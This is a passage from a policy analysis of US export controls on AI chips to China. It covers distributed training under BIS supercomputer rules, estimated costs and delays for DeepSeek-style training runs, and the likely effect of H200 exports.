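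Training across several sites could also avoid the special rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to supercomputers, which it defines as systems that reach a certain speed within a limited space. In 2023 BIS said that computers connected over long distances through the internet do not fit this definition. With DiLoCo, a developer could train one model across several sites, each small enough to stay below that speed. The individual chips would still need licences if they met the chip thresholds.

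### Denial, higher cost and delay

Whether adaptation has weakened a control depends on the control's purpose, which might be to prevent Chinese developers from training a certain kind of model, to make training more expensive, or to delay it.

The control on link speed failed to deny China models like V3. Denial also becomes harder over time, whatever the control limits. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in two years. Gupta and colleagues are more convincing on this point than on Tencent's hardware. Efficient methods may help American companies just as much, but that does not matter if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability.

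Controls have raised costs, but mostly by amounts a large company can afford. A 30% slowdown in V3's pre-training would have added only about $1.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. Training on H20s would have added more, between $1.8 million and $8.9 million on the figures above. Both sums are small compared with the $1.63 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent on servers. Higher costs matter more when a company also cannot buy extra chips, the situation Liang described.

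Delay is harder to measure because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have achieved without the controls. The eight-month figure allows a rough estimate. If a control divides a developer's effective computing power by a factor f, algorithmic progress makes up for the loss after

delay = 8 months × log₂(f)

The table applies this to several limits.

| Limit | Factor | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
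| H800 instead of H100, for a model like V3 | at most about 1.1 | 1 |
| H800 instead of H100, highest estimate from 2023 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Huawei's HBM shortage in 2025 | 2.5–3.8 | 11–15 |
| H20s instead of the same number of H800s | 3.3–6.7 | 14–22 |
| A tenth as many chips | 10 | 27 |

By this measure, Huawei's memory shortage caused a delay several times as long as the H800's slower links did. But the HBM row covers only Huawei's output, and Chinese developers also had Nvidia chips, so the delay for the whole country would be shorter. The H800 rows apply to runs of V3's size, and slow links could delay a larger run much more. In the simulations described earlier, jobs slowed sharply once they outgrew their network.

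The formula also assumes that a developer with fewer chips benefits from algorithmic progress as quickly as everyone else. Open publication makes this plausible for methods like MLA. If developers stopped publishing, or if important improvements required large experiments, the delay would be longer. The formula gives the time needed to reach a fixed level, but competitors with more chips continue to advance during that time.

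H200 exports could reverse much of the delay. The H200 matches the H100's link speed and has 43% more memory bandwidth, and it includes a type of HBM that companies are barred from selling to China separately. McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until at least 2028. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defends the sales in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying they will strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

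One argument CSIS makes against selling chips to China is that Nvidia could not meet demand, so every chip it sold there was one that a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States, could not buy. The 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring exporters to certify that their sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for US customers.

The limit on the number of chips may matter more than the limits on each chip's performance. Better software can recover arithmetic left idle by a slow link, but a cap on the number of chips creates no idle arithmetic to recover. However, IAPS, a US policy institute, expects in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that H200 exports would greatly improve China's capabilities even if they were capped at half of US sales.
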